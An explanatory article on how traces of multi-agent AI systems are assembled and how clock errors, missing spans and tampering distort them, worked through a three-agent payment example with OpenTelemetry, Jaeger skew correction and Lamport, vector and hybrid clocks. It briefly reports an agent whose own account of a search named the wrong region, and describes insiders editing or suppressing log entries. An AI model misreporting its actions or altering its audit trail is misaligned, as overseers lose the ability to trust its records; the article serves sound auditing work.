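# Integrity of Distributed Traces in Multi-Agent AI Systems: Clock Errors, Missing Records and Tamper-Evident Logs

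## What is a trace of a multi-agent system, and what would make it trustworthy?

A distributed trace is the joined record of one task across several programs, often on several machines. In a multi-agent AI system, many of those programs are agents. An agent is a language model running in a loop that picks the next step, calls tools such as a search engine or a payment service, and sends messages to other agents. Each agent, tool and server records its own part of the work. Software then joins the parts, and engineers, auditors and investigators use the result to decide what caused what, often with little other evidence. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) points out that when a person supervises an agent, that person's memory serves as an audit trail. Once the agent runs alone, the only record of its reasoning is whatever the surrounding software captured.

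Suppose a company uses three agents to pay its suppliers. Researcher R looks up account numbers, planner P decides what to do, and executor X makes payments by calling a tool that connects to a payment gateway, G. If money goes to the wrong account, someone will try to work out from the trace how it happened. How much they can conclude depends on how the trace was assembled and who wrote each part.

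### How the pieces join

A trace is made up of spans, each of which records one timed operation. In OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording how software runs, a span has a name, a start and end time, its own identifier, the identifier of its trace, and the identifier of its parent, the span that led to it. The root span has no parent. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* gives an example in which a root named "hello" has two children. All three spans have the same trace identifier, and each child has the root's identifier in its parent field, which is enough to draw the tree. A span can also link to spans other than its parent, for instance when one operation queues work that another program picks up much later, but these links are optional. The model comes from request tracing in large web services, where one click can set off work on thousands of machines. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems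 Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes Google's system for this kind of tracing.

For the tree to extend beyond one machine, each request must carry the identifiers, which engineers call context propagation. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* describes how the calling service attaches its trace identifier and current span identifier to the request, and the receiving service opens a new span under the same trace identifier and records the caller's span as the parent. On the web, the identifiers are sent in a header called `traceparent`. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines its format as 16 bytes for the trace identifier, 8 for the parent identifier, and one each for the version and flags. Agents that call tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools, can send the same values in a metadata field of the call.

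Messages between agents can work this way too, if someone has set it up. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this, tested on a planner agent that hands a plan to a coder agent. The tool writes a span when the planner sends the plan, puts the context into the message, then restores the context and writes another span when the coder receives it. In the payment case, P's instruction to X would carry the identifier of P's span. X's span would record P's span as its parent, and X's call to the payment tool would be one level below that.

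If the context is lost, nothing visibly fails. Under the W3C standard, a service that finds no `traceparent` header creates a new trace identifier and continues. X's payment would then appear in a separate trace, with no sign that P had requested it. According to Langfuse, which makes tracing software, the two ends of a Model Context Protocol call produce separate traces unless developers pass the context along. Between companies, the break may be deliberate. OpenTelemetry suggests that services consider ignoring context from outsiders they do not trust, and withholding their own from external services because internal identifiers can reveal how a system works. So if another firm runs G, G's record may never join the trace, and an investigator would have to match it by amount, reference or time.

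### Who writes the records

The harness, the software that runs the agent, usually writes most of the trace, and the language model writes almost none of it. The harness calls the model and carries out the tool calls in the model's output. It also determines the agent's standing instructions and tool interfaces, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*. Their monitoring software hooks into the framework that runs the agent, so it does not depend on the agent's description of what it did.

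OpenTelemetry has extended its format to this kind of software. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines spans for calling a model and executing a tool, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for creating and invoking an agent. These conventions are still changing, and they had no official release as of 21 August 2026, according to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*. Because prompts and outputs are often large and sensitive, the recording software should leave them out unless a user opts in. The arguments and results of tool calls are also optional, so a default trace of the payment would show investigators that X called the payment tool, and when, but not which account number X sent.

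When one agent calls another, both sides keep records. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, advises that the caller's side should record the invocation and the called agent's side should record its own model and tool calls. So P's harness records that P instructed X, X's harness records what X did next, and G keeps separate records for its own purposes. Whoever programmed the payment tool decides what is recorded inside it. OpenTelemetry notes that application code often executes tools directly, and encourages developers to add spans by hand where automatic recording misses them.

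This division of labour is less reassuring when all the agents run inside one process, as they do in several popular frameworks. A single harness may then write the records of R, P and X. Agreement between P's record and X's would then be weak evidence that they are accurate, since one program wrote both.

### Three basic tools

The times in a trace come from the clocks of different machines, which can disagree. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order of events that needs no clocks. He wrote *a* → *b* for "*a* happens before *b*" and gave three rules:

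1. If *a* and *b* are events in the same process and *a* comes first, then *a* → *b*.
2. If *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt by another process, then *a* → *b*.
3. If *a* → *b* and *b* → *c*, then *a* → *c*.

Two events are concurrent if neither happens before the other. R's sending of the account number happens before X's payment because R's message reached P, P then instructed X, and X then paid. Machines can compute the happens-before relation with lists of counters called vector clocks. *a* → *b* means that *a* could have influenced *b* through the recorded messages, not that it did. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, notes that a log can record that an agent produced a message, but never that the outcome would have differed without it. To establish that, someone has to replay the run without the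 message or use an equivalent test.

A cryptographic hash function takes data of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. The same data always gives the same hash, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find other data that gives it too. Anyone who kept the hash of a log entry can therefore check later whether the entry has changed, and hash chains extend this check to a whole log. The tool that Seyedghorban and colleagues built stores a SHA-256 hash of each message on its spans, which helps a reader match a sent message to a received one. However, this doesn't protect against someone who can rewrite the spans, because that person can also replace the hash with a new one.

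A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed exactly this data. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. A valid signature does not show that the data is accurate or when it was signed. It also does not quite identify an agent. X's harness normally holds X's private key, so a signature "by X" is a signature by whoever controls that software.

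### Five properties that are easy to confuse

People who call a log reliable, or tamper-proof, may have any of five properties in mind.

| Property | Meaning | How it could fail in the payment case |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | The party named as the writer of an entry did write it | Someone with access to the log adds an instruction to pay under P's name |
| Integrity | Entries have not changed since the writer committed them | Someone alters the account number in P's entry after the payment |
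| Order | The trace shows correctly which events came before which | The trace places R's warning before P's instruction |
| Completeness | Every relevant event is in the trace | R's warning is missing |
| Truth | The entries match what took place | X's entry gives one account number and the actual call carried another |

Signatures help check who wrote an entry, hashes whether it has been altered, and Lamport's relation the order of events. No comparable tool checks whether a trace is complete or true. A missing entry has no signature to check. Truth is even harder to check, because an entry can pass every cryptographic test and still have been false when it was written. Vispute and Kadam, who work at Oracle, describe this kind of error from a system they run, in which an agent reported a search in the region Montreal while its tool call specified Ashburn. A signature on the agent's report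 would have preserved the mistake. A second copy of the call exposes such a mismatch. Their design gets this copy from a small program that sits between the agent and its tools and logs each request and response to a directory the agent cannot alter.

Wang and colleagues' survey distinguishes three kinds of evidence in a trace: records that the harness emits during a run, links that a person or model infers afterwards, and the agent's own statements about its reasons or sources. It ranks the agent's statements as the least trustworthy. The survey also compared observability and provenance systems for protection against later changes, and found no mention of signing or other tamper evidence in their published descriptions. A trace from these systems is therefore only as trustworthy as the party that holds it, which is a problem for an audit because that party is often the one under examination.

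### Error, omission and falsification

Trace entries can be false or missing by accident. In OpenTelemetry's own three-span example, one child span starts at 18:52:58 and ends at 22:52:58, about four hours after its parent finished, which must be a typo. The spans still form a tree because identifiers, not times, link them, so a reader who looked only at the tree wouldn't notice the error. A clock that runs fast can also cause accidental errors of this kind.

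In a careless omission, nothing recorded is wrong, but a developer forgot to add a span for the payment tool or to pass the context from P to X. Traces can also be falsified deliberately. OpenTelemetry warns that attackers can send forged trace headers to manipulate tracing data, and W3C describes an outsider who forges colliding trace identifiers until the monitoring data become unusable. An insider can more simply edit the log or stop the harness from writing the entry.

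The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Hashes and signatures protect against people who change or forge records, but signing a timestamp from a fast clock doesn't make it more accurate. Gaps are harder to diagnose. A missing warning looks the same in the trace whether R's harness crashed, a developer forgot a line of code, or somebody suppressed the entry, so the gap alone is not evidence of a motive.

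### The payment

The events in the payment case happened as follows. Times are in milliseconds and are true times, meaning those a perfect clock would give. The clocks on the agents' machines may show different times.

| True time (ms) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | R sends the supplier's account number to P |
| 1,004 | P receives the account number |
| 1,010 | P instructs X to pay |
| 1,013 | X receives the instruction |
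| 1,016 | R sends P a warning that the account is unverified |
| 1,019 | P receives the warning |
| 1,020 | X calls the payment tool |
| 1,022 | G records the call |

With the money gone and the account still unverified, an investigator would ask whether X paid on P's instruction and whether anyone ignored the warning. If every harness passed the context along, parent links lead from P's instruction to X's call. R sent the warning to P and not to X, so its spans are on another branch of the tree, and the tree alone does not relate the two branches. A reader who turns to the timestamps will see that P had the warning at 1,019 ms and that X called the payment tool at 1,020 ms.

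## How do clock errors reverse cause and effect in a trace?

In the payment case, P received the warning 1 ms before X paid, and the clocks used in a real trace may disagree by far more. Suppose X's clock is 15 ms slow and the others are right.

| Event | Clock used | True time (ms) | Time in the trace (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P instructs X to pay | P | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| X receives the instruction | X | 1,013 | 998 |
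| R sends P the warning | R | 1,016 | 1,016 |
| P receives the warning | P | 1,019 | 1,019 |
| X calls the payment tool | X | 1,020 | 1,005 |
| G records the call | G | 1,022 | 1,022 |

X now seems to receive P's instruction 12 ms before P sent it, and to pay 5 ms before P sent it. This is a causal inversion, in which the timestamps place an effect before its cause. An investigator who has the parent link from P's span to X's would probably suspect a clock error, because a message can't arrive before it's sent.

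The effect on the question about the warning is harder to notice. X's payment, at 1,005, appears 11 ms before R sent the warning, so it looks as if there was no warning to ignore. No message runs from the warning to the payment, so this false order contradicts nothing else in the trace. X's clock only has to be more than 1 ms slow, not 15 ms, for the payment to appear before P's receipt of the warning.

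The same error makes X's outgoing call appear to take 17 ms to reach G when it took 2 ms, so an engineer might look for a slow network.

### Offset, drift and correction

*Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure* (Elbakoury and Sharma, 2026) models a clock's reading at true time *t* as *t* + δ + ε(*t*), where δ is a fixed offset and ε(*t*) is drift, the part of the error that changes over time. In the example, X's clock has an offset of −15 ms and no drift.

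Computer clocks drift because each one counts the oscillations of a crystal, and no two crystals oscillate at exactly the same rate. A clock that runs slow by 50 parts per million loses 50 microseconds every second. Without correction, it would be 15 ms behind after five minutes and more than four seconds behind after a day.

Correcting a clock can also distort a trace. Software can slew the clock, running it slightly fast or slow until it is right, or step it, setting the new time at once. Suppose X's clock steps forward by 15 ms between the arrival of the instruction and the payment. X's harness would record the two events at 998 and 1,020 ms, so 7 ms of work would appear to take 22 ms. After a backward step, a later event can get an earlier timestamp, so even a trace from a single computer can be out of order. Many programs time operations with a monotonic clock, a counter that only moves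 forward, which keeps the durations right. They still need the ordinary clock to place an operation on a timeline with other machines.

Most computers keep their clocks accurate with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). To estimate its clock error, a computer sends a request to a time server, records when the request left and when the reply arrived, and compares these times with the server's times of receipt and reply. The calculation treats the travel times of the request and reply as equal. If the request takes 10 ms and the reply takes 2 ms, the estimate will be off by 4 ms, and repeating the measurement over the same route won't reveal the mistake.

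According to Packt's *clock skew adjustment*, part of a book on tracing, NTP can bring servers' clocks only "maybe within a millisecond" of each other. Elbakoury and Sharma cite an accuracy of 0.5 to 2 ms. In their calculations, they assume a typical error of 10 to 100 microseconds on a local network and 500 microseconds or more across a wide-area network or cloud.

The Precision Time Protocol (PTP) exchanges similar messages, but suitable network cards and switches timestamp them in hardware, which removes most of the unpredictable delay inside the machines. Elbakoury and Sharma give its error as 50 to 100 nanoseconds within a cluster, rising to about 630 across racks if the switches between them are less suitable. They cite, assume or calculate these values, and their own physical tests of clock error used NTP.

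Elbakoury and Sharma point out that neither protocol attaches an error estimate to each timestamp. X's timestamp of 1,005 looks the same whether the clock was off by a microsecond or by 15 ms. Some systems record an interval of possible times, but an ordinary trace has only a single time for each event.

### How much error is too much?

Let ε be the largest error between any two of the clocks, and let Δ*t*min be the shortest time between a cause on one machine and its effect on another. Timestamps are certain to put every cause before its effect only while ε < Δ*t*min. In the payment case, the shortest such gap is the 2 ms between X's call and G's record of it, so every pair of clocks must agree to within 2 ms. A larger error may lengthen the recorded gap rather than reverse the order, but the correct order is no longer guaranteed.

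The rule guarantees the correct order only for pairs of events that messages connect. P's receipt of the warning and X's payment were concurrent and 1 ms apart, so clocks that agree to within 2 ms would satisfy the rule but could still show them in either order.

Sharma, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Time, Causality, and Observability Failures in Distributed AI Inference Systems*, tested the rule on a pipeline built around a language model. Separate stages produced requests, prepared them, ran the model, and processed and monitored the output. Each stage ran on its own server in the same rack. The team aligned the clocks to within a millisecond before each run and switched off automatic synchronisation so that it couldn't interfere. They then shifted only the model stage's timestamps, by 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 or 50 ms, and counted impossible timestamps, such as a message recorded as received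 before it was sent.

They found no such cases at shifts up to 3 ms and clear ones at 5 ms. They didn't test 4 ms, so the threshold is somewhere between 3 and 5 ms. The results were qualitatively the same with two messaging systems, Kafka and ZeroMQ.

The threshold was a few milliseconds, even though the model took hundreds of milliseconds to answer, because most of the violations came from comparing when the model stage sent a piece of text with when the next stage received it. The gap between those two events was only the time the text spent in transit and in buffers. The 3 to 5 ms range applies to this pipeline on this network, and a faster connection would leave less room for error.

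Throughput stayed nearly the same and the outputs remained correct, because the team altered only the times written into the records and left the operating systems' clocks alone. Operators may therefore miss the problem, since a dashboard that tracks speed and errors would look normal while the trace put events in the wrong order.

In early runs from the same work, automatic synchronisation services brought back large errors after the team had corrected the clocks by hand, and some machines were more than 600 ms away from the reference clock. Clocks may therefore disagree even when a synchronisation service is switched on. In some longer runs, violations slowed or stopped although the team had left the artificial shift in place, and the team thinks the clocks had drifted relative to each other. An offset measured the morning after an incident may therefore differ from the offset during it.

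Sharma and colleagues suggest a simple alarm that is 1 if the past 30 seconds contain no impossible timestamps and 0 otherwise. It would catch the payment case, where X receives an instruction before P sends it in the trace. But if X's clock were only 2 ms slow, the trace would show the instruction arriving 1 ms after P sent it. The alarm would stay at 1, even though the trace wrongly put the payment before P received the warning.

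The paper lists several limits. The experiments used one pipeline on ordinary hardware in a controlled setting, shifted timestamps rather than real clocks, and had a model stage that finished its answer before sending it. Some later runs also differed in length, so the totals are not comparable. The paper covers only accidental error. Deliberately setting a clock back to backdate an entry is a different problem, which calls for timestamps from a trusted outside party.

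### How likely is an inversion?

The rule concerns the worst case. Knowing the typical size of clock errors also makes it possible to calculate how often a message will appear to arrive before it was sent. Elbakoury and Sharma's paper derives this frequency in a few lines.

Suppose machine *i* sends a message at true time *t* and machine *j* receives it *L* later. If their clocks have errors δᵢ and δⱼ, the trace shows the sending at *t* + δᵢ and the receipt at *t* + *L* + δⱼ. The receipt appears first when

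*t* + *L* + δⱼ < *t* + δᵢ, which is the same as δᵢ − δⱼ > *L*.

The order is reversed, in other words, when the sender's clock is ahead of the receiver's by more than the message's travel time. Now assume that the two errors are independent and that each follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Variances of independent errors add, so the difference has variance 2σ² and standard deviation σ√2. This gives

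P(inversion) = 1 − Φ(*L* / (σ√2)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below *z*. P's instruction took 3 ms to reach X. With σ = 5 ms, *L* / (σ√2) is 3 / 7.07, or 0.42, and the probability is about 34%. With σ = 0.5 ms the ratio is 4.24 and the probability is about 0.001%. Reducing the clock error by a factor of ten makes the inversion about 30,000 times less likely.

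The formula also works for any two events on different machines that are a known time apart. The table applies it to some gaps from the payment case and to a two-second step.

| True gap | σ = 0.5 ms | σ = 5 ms | σ = 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms (P receives the warning, X pays) | 8% | 44% | 49% |
| 3 ms (P sends the instruction, X receives it) | 0.001% | 34% | 48% |
| 10 ms (P sends the instruction, X pays) | practically 0 | 8% | 44% |
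| 2,000 ms (a slow agent step) | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

No entry reaches 50%, because an error much larger than the gap is as likely to lengthen the gap as to reverse it. With errors that large, a reader can learn almost nothing about the order of events from the timestamps.

Elbakoury and Sharma label most of their results for large clusters as illustrative, but they also ran a physical test on five computers synchronised by NTP. They sent 100,000 messages in a known order, covering all 20 combinations of sender and receiver, and 44.978% appeared in the wrong order. They describe this rate as consistent with the formula at σ = 0.5 ms.

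The pattern behind that percentage fits the assumptions less well. Whether a message was reversed depended on its direction, because the offsets between the machines persisted. If one computer's clock is steadily ahead of another's by more than the travel time, nearly every message it sends to the other will appear reversed and none of the replies will. About half of the messages between them will then appear reversed, which may be why the total was close to 45%. The formula is therefore better read as the chance that a randomly chosen pair of machines has a problem than as a separate 34% chance for each message between P and X. If X's clock is steadily 15 ms slow, every instruction from P will appear out of order, so a hundred traces that agree on the order are no better evidence for it than one.

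A Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, fit the measured errors better both on a quiet network and under two levels of load. Large errors are therefore more common than a Gaussian with the same σ predicts, so the very small probabilities in the table are probably too low. Adding load didn't make the extreme errors larger in this test.

The two timing studies should not count as independent confirmation of each other. Sharma and Elbakoury are authors of both.

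### Which agent systems are at risk?

An agent that calls a language model often waits several seconds for the answer. If P spends two seconds deciding what to do with R's message, a clock error of a few milliseconds won't make the decision appear to come before the message. Ordinary NTP is accurate enough to avoid that, and many traces of slow agents will show the main steps in the right order even if nobody has taken special care with the clocks.

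But those seconds protect only the order of events on either side of a slow step. When P's decision is ready, its harness sends it to X within milliseconds, so that handoff is as vulnerable to reordering as the one in Sharma and colleagues' pipeline. Agents that pass messages along without calling a model in between have little margin for clock error. Streaming, in which a model sends each piece of text as soon as it is ready, leaves even less, and Sharma and colleagues expect it to shorten the smallest gap. Agents that run inside a single process all read the same clock, so skew between machines can't reorder their events.

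Long steps can also hide a clock error that matters for other measurements. *The Trace Timeline Whose Timestamps Were Stamped by the Client Clock* (tianpan.co, 2026) gives the example of a clock that is 50 ms off. Nobody would notice the error next to a four-second model call, but it spoils a measurement of how long the user waited for the first word.

Machines outside a data centre are a bigger worry, because nobody may be checking their clocks. A user can set a laptop's clock by hand, and software on the laptop will stamp its spans with that time. According to the same post, OpenTelemetry's browser software makes this worse. The software measures durations with a monotonic counter but takes the starting point from the computer's ordinary clock. If the laptop sleeps overnight, the starting point isn't refreshed, and new spans can be dated hours or days in the past. Their durations may still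 be right, so each span looks plausible by itself.

Errors this large distort the traces of even slow agents, and they occur on servers too. colinpaice.blog's *Opentelemetry* (2026) describes a trace that joined records from a Linux machine and an IBM mainframe whose clocks were about 26 seconds apart. The transaction took 56.5 ms, but on the screen it appeared to take more than 26 seconds, with the mainframe's spans squashed against the right-hand edge.

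### Automatic correction

The blog's author fixed the display by changing one setting in Jaeger, a widely used open-source program for storing and viewing traces. Jaeger can move spans to compensate for clock skew, using the fact that a parent span normally begins before its child and ends after it. Jaeger's *Configuration* and the code documentation in pkg.go.dev's *adjuster* (2025) describe the main steps, and a later version on pkg.go.dev adds the details about hosts and limits:

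1. When somebody opens a trace, Jaeger finds the parent of each span from its parent identifier.
2. It compares the machines that produced the two spans, using attributes such as the host name or network address. If they match, it expects no skew between them.
3. If the machines differ, it checks whether the child starts before its parent or ends after it. Either one counts as a sign of skew.
4. It calculates the shift that would put the child in the middle of the parent, as if the request and the reply had taken equally long.
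5. If the shift is within a maximum that the operator has set, Jaeger moves the child and adds a warning that gives the size of the shift. It ignores larger shifts.

With the maximum correction set to 30 seconds, Jaeger can correct a 26-second error and move the mainframe's spans back into place. Jaeger's documentation gives 30 seconds only as an example. The default is zero, which turns the correction off, as colinpaice.blog confirmed in August 2026.

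Earlier versions of Jaeger behaved differently. The developers disabled the correction by default in version 1.20, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *github jaegertracing/jaeger v1.20.0*. The notes cite a discussion in which, according to tianpan.co, Jaeger's maintainers called the feature "considered harmful". Early releases of version 2 accidentally brought it back. The developer dnaka91 (2025), in *Apply "Max Clock Skew Adjust" setting*, found that these releases ignored the operator's setting and always allowed shifts of up to one second. An investigator with an old export therefore needs to know which version produced it, since the configuration file alone may be misleading.

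Honeycomb accepts incoming timestamps as correct and lets users write rules to shift them. Elastic's trace viewer corrects for skew. A user complained in the forum post *Is is possible to disable clock skew adjustment for APM dashboard (kibana)* that the correction failed to preserve the relative positions of smaller spans inside a larger one.

Jaeger's method centres the child span within the parent span, which gives the wrong correction when the instruction and the reply take different times to travel. Suppose P's span begins when P sends the instruction, at 1,010 ms, and ends when P receives X's reply, at 1,033 ms. X's span truly runs from 1,013 to 1,024 ms, but X's slow clock records it as 998 to 1,009 ms. The parent span lasts 23 ms and the child span 11 ms, which leaves 12 ms for the two journeys. Jaeger would allow 6 ms for each and move X's span to 1,016 to 1,027 ms, a shift of 18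 ms. The correct shift is 15 ms, because the instruction took 3 ms and the reply took 9 ms.

X's payment moves with the span, from 1,005 to 1,023. If G belongs to another firm and keeps its own log, that log still shows the call at 1,022. The correction has fixed the inversion between P and X but created a new one, in which G records a payment 1 ms before X makes it. It also makes the instruction appear to take 6 ms instead of 3 and the reply 6 ms instead of 9, so an engineer looking for the slow reply would find nothing unusual.

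For a time, the correction could also give a span the wrong length. The later documentation on pkg.go.dev lists a child's start and log timestamps among the values Jaeger changes, but not its end. NewReleases' *Backend Changes* records that the developers made the correction "also adjust endtimestamp" only in version 2.17.0. *Jaeger v2.17.0*, a summary on yrkan.com, dates that release to 30 March 2026. In earlier version 2 releases, X's span would presumably have started at 1,016 and still ended at 1,009, before its own start. If X's clock had been 15 ms fast instead, the span would have run from 1,016 to 1,039, making 11 ms of work look like 23 ms.

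The method is also less reliable for agent traces, because a child span may properly outlast its parent. P might hand a task to X and end its own span at once, while X keeps working. The test treats X's later end time as a sign of skew, so Jaeger may move X's span even though both clocks are right. Jaeger can also fail to adjust a span when its parent is missing. In *Improve filtering out middle span by SpanExportingPredicate*, quaff (2023) reported that Jaeger skipped the adjustment and gave a warning after a filter removed a span from the middle of a trace.

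Correcting timestamps can also hide a faulty clock. The corrected timeline looks orderly, and readers see Jaeger's warnings only if they open the affected spans. Jaeger makes the changes when it retrieves a trace, and the setting applies to every trace that the query service returns. Anyone who needs the trace as evidence should therefore ask for the timestamps the harnesses originally recorded and any measurements of the clocks' offsets from that day.

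With the original timestamps, the parent link gives a range of possible payment times rather than Jaeger's single corrected time. If P's clock is right, X's 11 ms span must fit between 1,010 and 1,033, so it began between 1,010 and 1,022. X paid 7 ms after its span began, which puts the payment between 1,017 and 1,029. If G's clock is right too, G's record lowers the latest possible payment time to 1,022. P received the warning at 1,019, which is inside both ranges, so the timestamps can't show whether X paid before or after P received it.

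## Can the order of events be established without trusting clocks?

Even if perfect clocks put the events of the payment case in the right order, the timestamps could mislead an investigator. R sent its warning at 1,016 ms and X paid at 1,020 ms, so X appears to have ignored the warning, but R sent it only to P. To judge X, an investigator needs to know what information could have reached it before it paid. The investigator can work this out from the messages between the agents, without any clock, if each process counts its events and sends its counts with each message.

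### Lamport clocks

Lamport gave the simplest way of counting in the same 1978 paper that defined happens-before. Each process keeps a single number. In their usual form, the rules are:

1. At each event, the process adds one to its number and gives the event the result.
2. Every message carries the number of the event that sent it.
3. When a message arrives, the process takes the larger of its own number and the message's, then adds one.

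In the payment case, R sends the account number at 1, P receives it at 2 and instructs X at 3, X receives the instruction at 4 and pays at 5, and G records the call at 6. The numbers rise along every chain of messages, so if *a* → *b*, then *a* has the smaller number. The numbers would be the same whether X's clock was 15 ms slow or a year slow.

The converse doesn't hold. R's warning is R's second event, so it gets the number 2. That is less than the payment's 5, yet no chain of messages leads from the warning to the payment. Lamport explained why choosing the numbers differently wouldn't help. If a smaller number always meant "happens before", any two concurrent events would need equal numbers. The warning is concurrent with both P's instruction and X's payment, so all three would need the same number. But the instruction happens before the payment, so its number must be smaller.

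Sorting a trace by Lamport number can therefore also put events in the wrong order. The warning has the number 2 and P's instruction has 3, although P sent the instruction 6 ms before R sent the warning. A reader who took the numbers for times would blame P for ordering the payment after R had sent the warning. The numbers can only rule out influence. The payment has the number 5, so it can't have influenced the warning, which has 2.

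### Vector clocks

A vector clock replaces the single number with a list that has one entry per process. All entries start at zero. At each event, a process adds one to its own entry, and every message carries a copy of the sender's list. For each entry, the receiver keeps the larger of its own value and the incoming one, then adds one to its own entry for the receipt.

| Event | True time (ms) | Lamport clock | Vector clock (P, R, X, G) |
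|---|---|---|---|
| R sends P the account number | 1,000 | 1 | (0,1,0,0) |
| P receives the account number | 1,004 | 2 | (1,1,0,0) |
| P instructs X to pay | 1,010 | 3 | (2,1,0,0) |
| X receives the instruction | 1,013 | 4 | (2,1,1,0) |
| R sends P the warning | 1,016 | 2 | (0,2,0,0) |
| P receives the warning | 1,019 | 4 | (3,2,0,0) |
| X calls the payment tool | 1,020 | 5 | (2,1,2,0) |
| G records the call | 1,022 | 6 | (2,1,2,1) |

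One vector is smaller than another if none of its entries is larger and at least one is smaller. Then *a* → *b* exactly when V(*a*) < V(*b*), and if neither vector is smaller, the events are concurrent. Schwarz and Mattern (1994), in *Detecting causal relationships in distributed computations*, prove this by showing that each entry of V(*a*) counts the events of one process that could have influenced *a*.

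The warning has the vector (0,2,0,0) and the payment has (2,1,2,0). R's entry is larger in the warning and X's entry is larger in the payment, so the two events are concurrent. For any two events on different processes, a reader only needs to compare the entries for those two processes. The payment's vector has a 1 for R because X had received information about R's first event but not its second. If P had forwarded the warning and X had received it before paying, the payment's vector would have been (4,2,3,0), and the warning would have come before the payment.

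The vectors also rule out the error by P that the Lamport numbers suggested, because P's instruction, (2,1,0,0), is concurrent with the warning too. Vector clocks can't settle whether P should have cancelled the payment once the warning arrived, because they don't measure time. P had 1 ms to act, but the vectors would be the same if X had waited an hour before paying and P had done nothing.

### Keeping the time as well

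A hybrid logical clock combines a time with a counter. The time is the latest the process has seen, whether on its own clock or in a message it received. The counter goes back to zero if the process's own clock has moved past every earlier value, and otherwise goes up by one. Readers sort events by time first and use the counter to break ties.

With X's clock 15 ms slow and the others right, the payment case looks like this:

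| Event | Ordinary timestamp | Hybrid timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| P instructs X to pay | 1,010 | (1,010, 0) |
| X receives the instruction | 998 | (1,010, 1) |
| X calls the payment tool | 1,005 | (1,010, 2) |
| R sends P the warning | 1,016 | (1,016, 0) |
| G records the call | 1,022 | (1,022, 0) |

The instruction now comes before its receipt, so the causal inversion is gone. A hybrid clock puts every cause before its effect, but it orders concurrent events by the physical clocks, which are wrong here. The payment therefore still comes before the warning, as it did with ordinary timestamps.

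It also lets one bad clock affect the others. If P's clock were an hour fast, X would adopt P's time on receiving the instruction, and X's counter would climb for an hour until X's own clock caught up. The note *Hybrid logical clock* points out that the counter can overflow when a machine's clock is far behind another's. In ordinary use the counter resets often and stays small, so the timestamp takes little space. Demirbas and Kulkarni, in *Highly Auditable Distributed Systems*, propose hybrid clocks for tracing dependencies and hidden concurrency bugs in systems where people also want to know the time.

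Another approach is to admit the clock's error and record it. TrueTime, the clock service behind Google's Spanner database, gives an interval that should contain the true time. Suppose two events have readings *t*₁ and *t*₂ with uncertainties ε₁ and ε₂. The first event certainly came first if its interval ends before the other begins:

*t*₁ + ε₁ < *t*₂ − ε₂, which is the same as *t*₂ − *t*₁ > ε₁ + ε₂.

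If the intervals overlap, the readings don't establish the order. According to *Hybrid Logical Clocks* (2014), a blog post by one of the designers of hybrid clocks, TrueTime had an uncertainty of about 6 ms even with GPS receivers and atomic clocks. With that uncertainty, the warning and the payment would have to be more than 12 ms apart for their intervals not to overlap, but they are only 4 ms apart. An uncertainty of 1 ms in each reading would be enough to show that R sent the warning before X paid. To show that P received it before X paid, each uncertainty would have to be below 0.5 ms.

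*On the use of Clocks to Enforce Consistency in the Cloud* (2015) describes how Spanner avoids overlaps by delaying reads and commits until the clock uncertainty has passed. CockroachDB, a similar database, instead uses hybrid clocks and doesn't assume special hardware. A wait of a few milliseconds is a significant delay for a busy database, but it would matter very little to an agent that spends seconds on each model call.

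Elbakoury and Sharma bring intervals into tracing with a system called TempoTrace, which attaches an uncertainty to every span. They aim for an uncertainty of 220 nanoseconds per span on well-synchronised hardware, so two spans more than 440 nanoseconds apart have a definite order. For closer spans, and for any span whose uncertainty is above about 655 microseconds, the system falls back on a compressed vector clock. This clock never misses a real link between two events, but because of the compression it occasionally reports one between concurrent events, 468 times in 200 million trials with four participants. Elbakoury and Sharma consider this kind of error safe for finding bottlenecks, since a false link can't hide a real cause. It is not safe for assigning blame, because a false link could make X appear to have known about the warning.

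An interval can also mislead when the reported uncertainty is smaller than the clock's actual error. If X's clock is 15 ms slow but its harness reports an uncertainty of 1 ms, the payment gets an interval from 1,004 to 1,006, and a reader will confidently put it before the warning.

### What each method costs

| Method | Extra data on each message | Can it show that events are concurrent? | What it relies on |
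|---|---|---|---|
| Lamport clock | One number | No | Every message carries the number |
| Vector clock | One number per process | Yes | Every message carries the list |
| Hybrid clock | A time and a small counter | No | Every message carries the timestamp, and clocks are roughly right |
| Uncertainty interval | None | No | The stated bound on clock error is true |

Vector clocks are the only method here that could clear X, but they also require the most data. Schwarz and Mattern report a result by Bernadette Charron-Bost showing that this is hard to avoid. For any number of processes *N*, some runs need vectors with at least *N* entries for comparisons between vectors to give the happens-before relation exactly.

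A fixed list of processes doesn't suit agent systems, which often create agents during a run. Implementations usually store pairs of a process name and a count instead, and leave out processes whose count is zero. A new agent then appears in another agent's vector only after a message carrying its count arrives. But the pairs accumulate, because an agent that finished long ago may have influenced everything since, and deleting its entry would make it impossible to compare later events with its own. If a pair takes 24 bytes, a planner that has heard from 1,000 short-lived agents adds 24 kilobytes to every message, compared with 26 bytes for the identifiers in a trace header.

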